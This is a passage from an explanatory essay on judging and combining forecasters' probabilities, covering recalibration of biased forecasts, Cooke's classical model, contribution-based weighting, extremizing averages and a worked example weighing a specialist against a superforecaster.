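A listener can make this mistake without knowing it. Suppose a follower has been giving a 20% chance to changes that happen 60% of the time. The listener learns to read 20% as 60%, which multiplies the odds by six. The follower then notices the errors and starts saying 60%. If the listener keeps multiplying the odds by six, 60% becomes 90%, which is 30 points too high. Superforecasters raised their expectations of AI considerably between 2022 and 2026, so a correction based on their 2022 errors may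 well be too large today.

A bias can also reverse. Experts who had predicted too many Ebola cases went on to predict too few COVID-19 cases. People in the same field may even need opposite corrections. Todd advised expecting things later than the leaders of AI companies promised, while most other people's dates for AI achievements were too late.

When a listener can't tell whether a bias has ended, a partial correction is safest. Suppose that when the follower says 20%, the true probability is equally likely to be 60%, as it was in the past, or 20%. The best estimate is 40%, which will be 20 points off either way and adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. A full correction, or none, will be right half the time and 40 points off the other half, which adds 0.08 on average.

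### Cooke's test questions

Most experts have no track record, so Roger Cooke, who works on risk analysis, devised a way to create one in an afternoon. In his method, the classical model, experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from the same field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one.

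On 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find that about one correct answer falls below the low figure, nine fall between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored.

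| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Narrowness scores usually differ between experts by a few times at most, while calibration scores can differ by thousands of times, so one or two experts often receive most of the weight. This is harsh on an attentive person with a poor record, because it discards knowledge that recalibration would have made usable.

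Critics have asked whether the weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen held back one test question at a time, set the weights from the others, and found no clear advantage over weighting all experts equally. Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight, and the researcher then uses the higher weight to predict that same question.

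Abigail Colson and Cooke later re-examined 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. By Cooke's combined measure, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. They won because the weighted combinations were about twice as informative, although they were less well calibrated on the new questions than the equally weighted ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a listener minds ranges that are too narrow, so the result is less reassuring for someone worried mainly about overconfident experts.

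### What each person adds

Cooke's method scores each expert alone. In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed scoring people by how much they improve the group's forecast. Their method compares the scores of the group's average forecast with and without each person. Anyone who makes the group worse gets no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how much they help.

Suppose two people who follow a field read the same news and both give each of five events an 80% chance. A third person, who knows less, gives the first four a 55% chance and the fifth 30%. The first four happen and the fifth doesn't.

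| | Own Brier score | Group's score without them |
|---|---|---|
| First follower | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Second follower | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Third person | 0.180 | 0.160 |

All three people together score 0.144. Removing either follower hardly changes the score, because the other says the same thing. Removing the third person makes it clearly worse, even though that person has the worst individual score. Five questions are too few to tell whether the third person was skilled or lucky, but an accurate outsider may be most useful to a listener who has already heard from several followers.

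Budescu and Chen tried their method on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. It did better than both a simple average and weighting people by their own accuracy. They found similar results with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues published a statistical model that divides forecasters' errors in another way, into bias, lack of information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in someone's forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the variation unrelated to them. Using data from the Good Judgment Project, they estimated that training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters all improved accuracy largely by reducing noise.

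A listener can reduce the noise in a person's forecasts but can't add information the person lacks. Suppose a follower's forecasts swing at random by about 15 percentage points around their usual opinion, depending on the morning's headlines. The swings add 0.15², or 0.0225, to their Brier score. If the listener asks on four separate days and averages the answers, the swings add only about 0.006. The listener can therefore get some of what makes superforecasters better from an attentive person by asking more than once.

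### When to push an average outwards

The average of two forecasts always gets a Brier score, where lower is better, at least as good as the average of their separate scores. If one person says 60% and another 80%, and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. But Lam (2013), in *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement*, found that when two people are equally reliable, splitting the difference always improves the Brier score but generally makes calibration worse.

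Averaging people's forecasts can give a probability that is too cautious, because they may have different information. Suppose events of some kind happen half the time, and two well-calibrated people both give the same event a 70% chance for unrelated reasons. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they multiply the odds by 49/9, which makes the probability 84%. With five such people it would be almost 99%, but the average would still be 70%.

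Researchers often correct for this by pushing averages towards 0 or 1, which also helps correct for random error. Someone who should say 98% can easily be 10 points too low but not 10 points too high, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

But if all five people got their 70% from the same article, the right answer is still 70%, and moving it further from 50% makes it worse. The adjustment also does harm if they are overconfident to begin with. It works best when people are well calibrated, have different sources and haven't yet shared what they know, which is seldom true of people who follow the same field.

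The push should also be away from the base rate, which may not be 50%. Suppose a type of event happens 20% of the time, and two well-calibrated people with separate evidence each say 40%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and together their evidence raises the probability to 64%. A formula that pushes every forecast away from 50% would have put the combined forecast below 40%.

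### A specialist and a superforecaster

Suppose a listener wants to know whether electric lorries will make up at least 10% of a country's new lorry sales next year. A specialist who has followed the industry for years says 80%. A superforecaster who has read about it for an hour says 30%.

The specialist has made 30 scored forecasts of about 80% on this industry, and 18 came true. If the listener starts by assuming the 80% is accurate, and gives that assumption the weight of ten forecasts, eight of which came true, the corrected figure is (8 + 18)/40, or 65%. The superforecaster's 30% needs no correction, because the superforecaster has 400 scored forecasts and is well calibrated.

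The listener then has to judge how far each figure is likely to be from the best possible forecast. If the specialist's typical error is *a* and the superforecaster's is *b*, and the two errors are independent, the best weight for the specialist is *b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

| What the listener knows | Specialist's typical error | Superforecaster's typical error | Weight on specialist | Combined forecast |
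|---|---|---|---|---|
| The superforecaster has answered many similar questions, and sales change slowly | 15 points | 10 points | 31% | 41% |
| The superforecaster's record is all on politics | 15 points | 20 points | 64% | 52% |
| The record is all on politics, and sales have recently sped up | 20 points | 30 points | 69% | 54% |
| The record is all on politics, and the specialist has only five scored forecasts, of which three came true | 25 points | 20 points | 39% | 47% |

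In the last row, the short record also changes how the listener reads the specialist's 80%, which becomes (8 + 3)/15, or 73%.

The typical errors are guesses. A record of 30 forecasts leaves about 9 points of uncertainty in the specialist's corrected figure, but the rest of the error depends on how well each person's past questions match this one. A faster market makes both people less reliable, but probably hurts the superforecaster more, because someone new to the industry has to rely on how often sales have jumped in the past. That is a reason to give the specialist more weight, but the listener should move some of it back if the specialist expects fast progress in every technology, as the AI specialists did with green hydrogen.

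The guesses don't have to be very good, because the combined forecast moves by only 13 points across the four rows even though the specialist's weight more than doubles. Relying on only one person would give a forecast of either 30% or about 65%.

Before choosing weights, the listener can follow Elga's advice by telling the superforecaster what the specialist knows and asking for a new forecast. For example, the specialist may know that a supermarket chain has ordered 5,000 electric lorries for delivery in the spring. If the superforecaster then moves from 30% to 60%, most of the disagreement came from having different information, and the new figure is probably better than any weighted average of the old ones. If the superforecaster already knew about the order and thinks that such deliveries usually arrive late, the listener can ask the specialist how many of the last ten large orders arrived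 on time.
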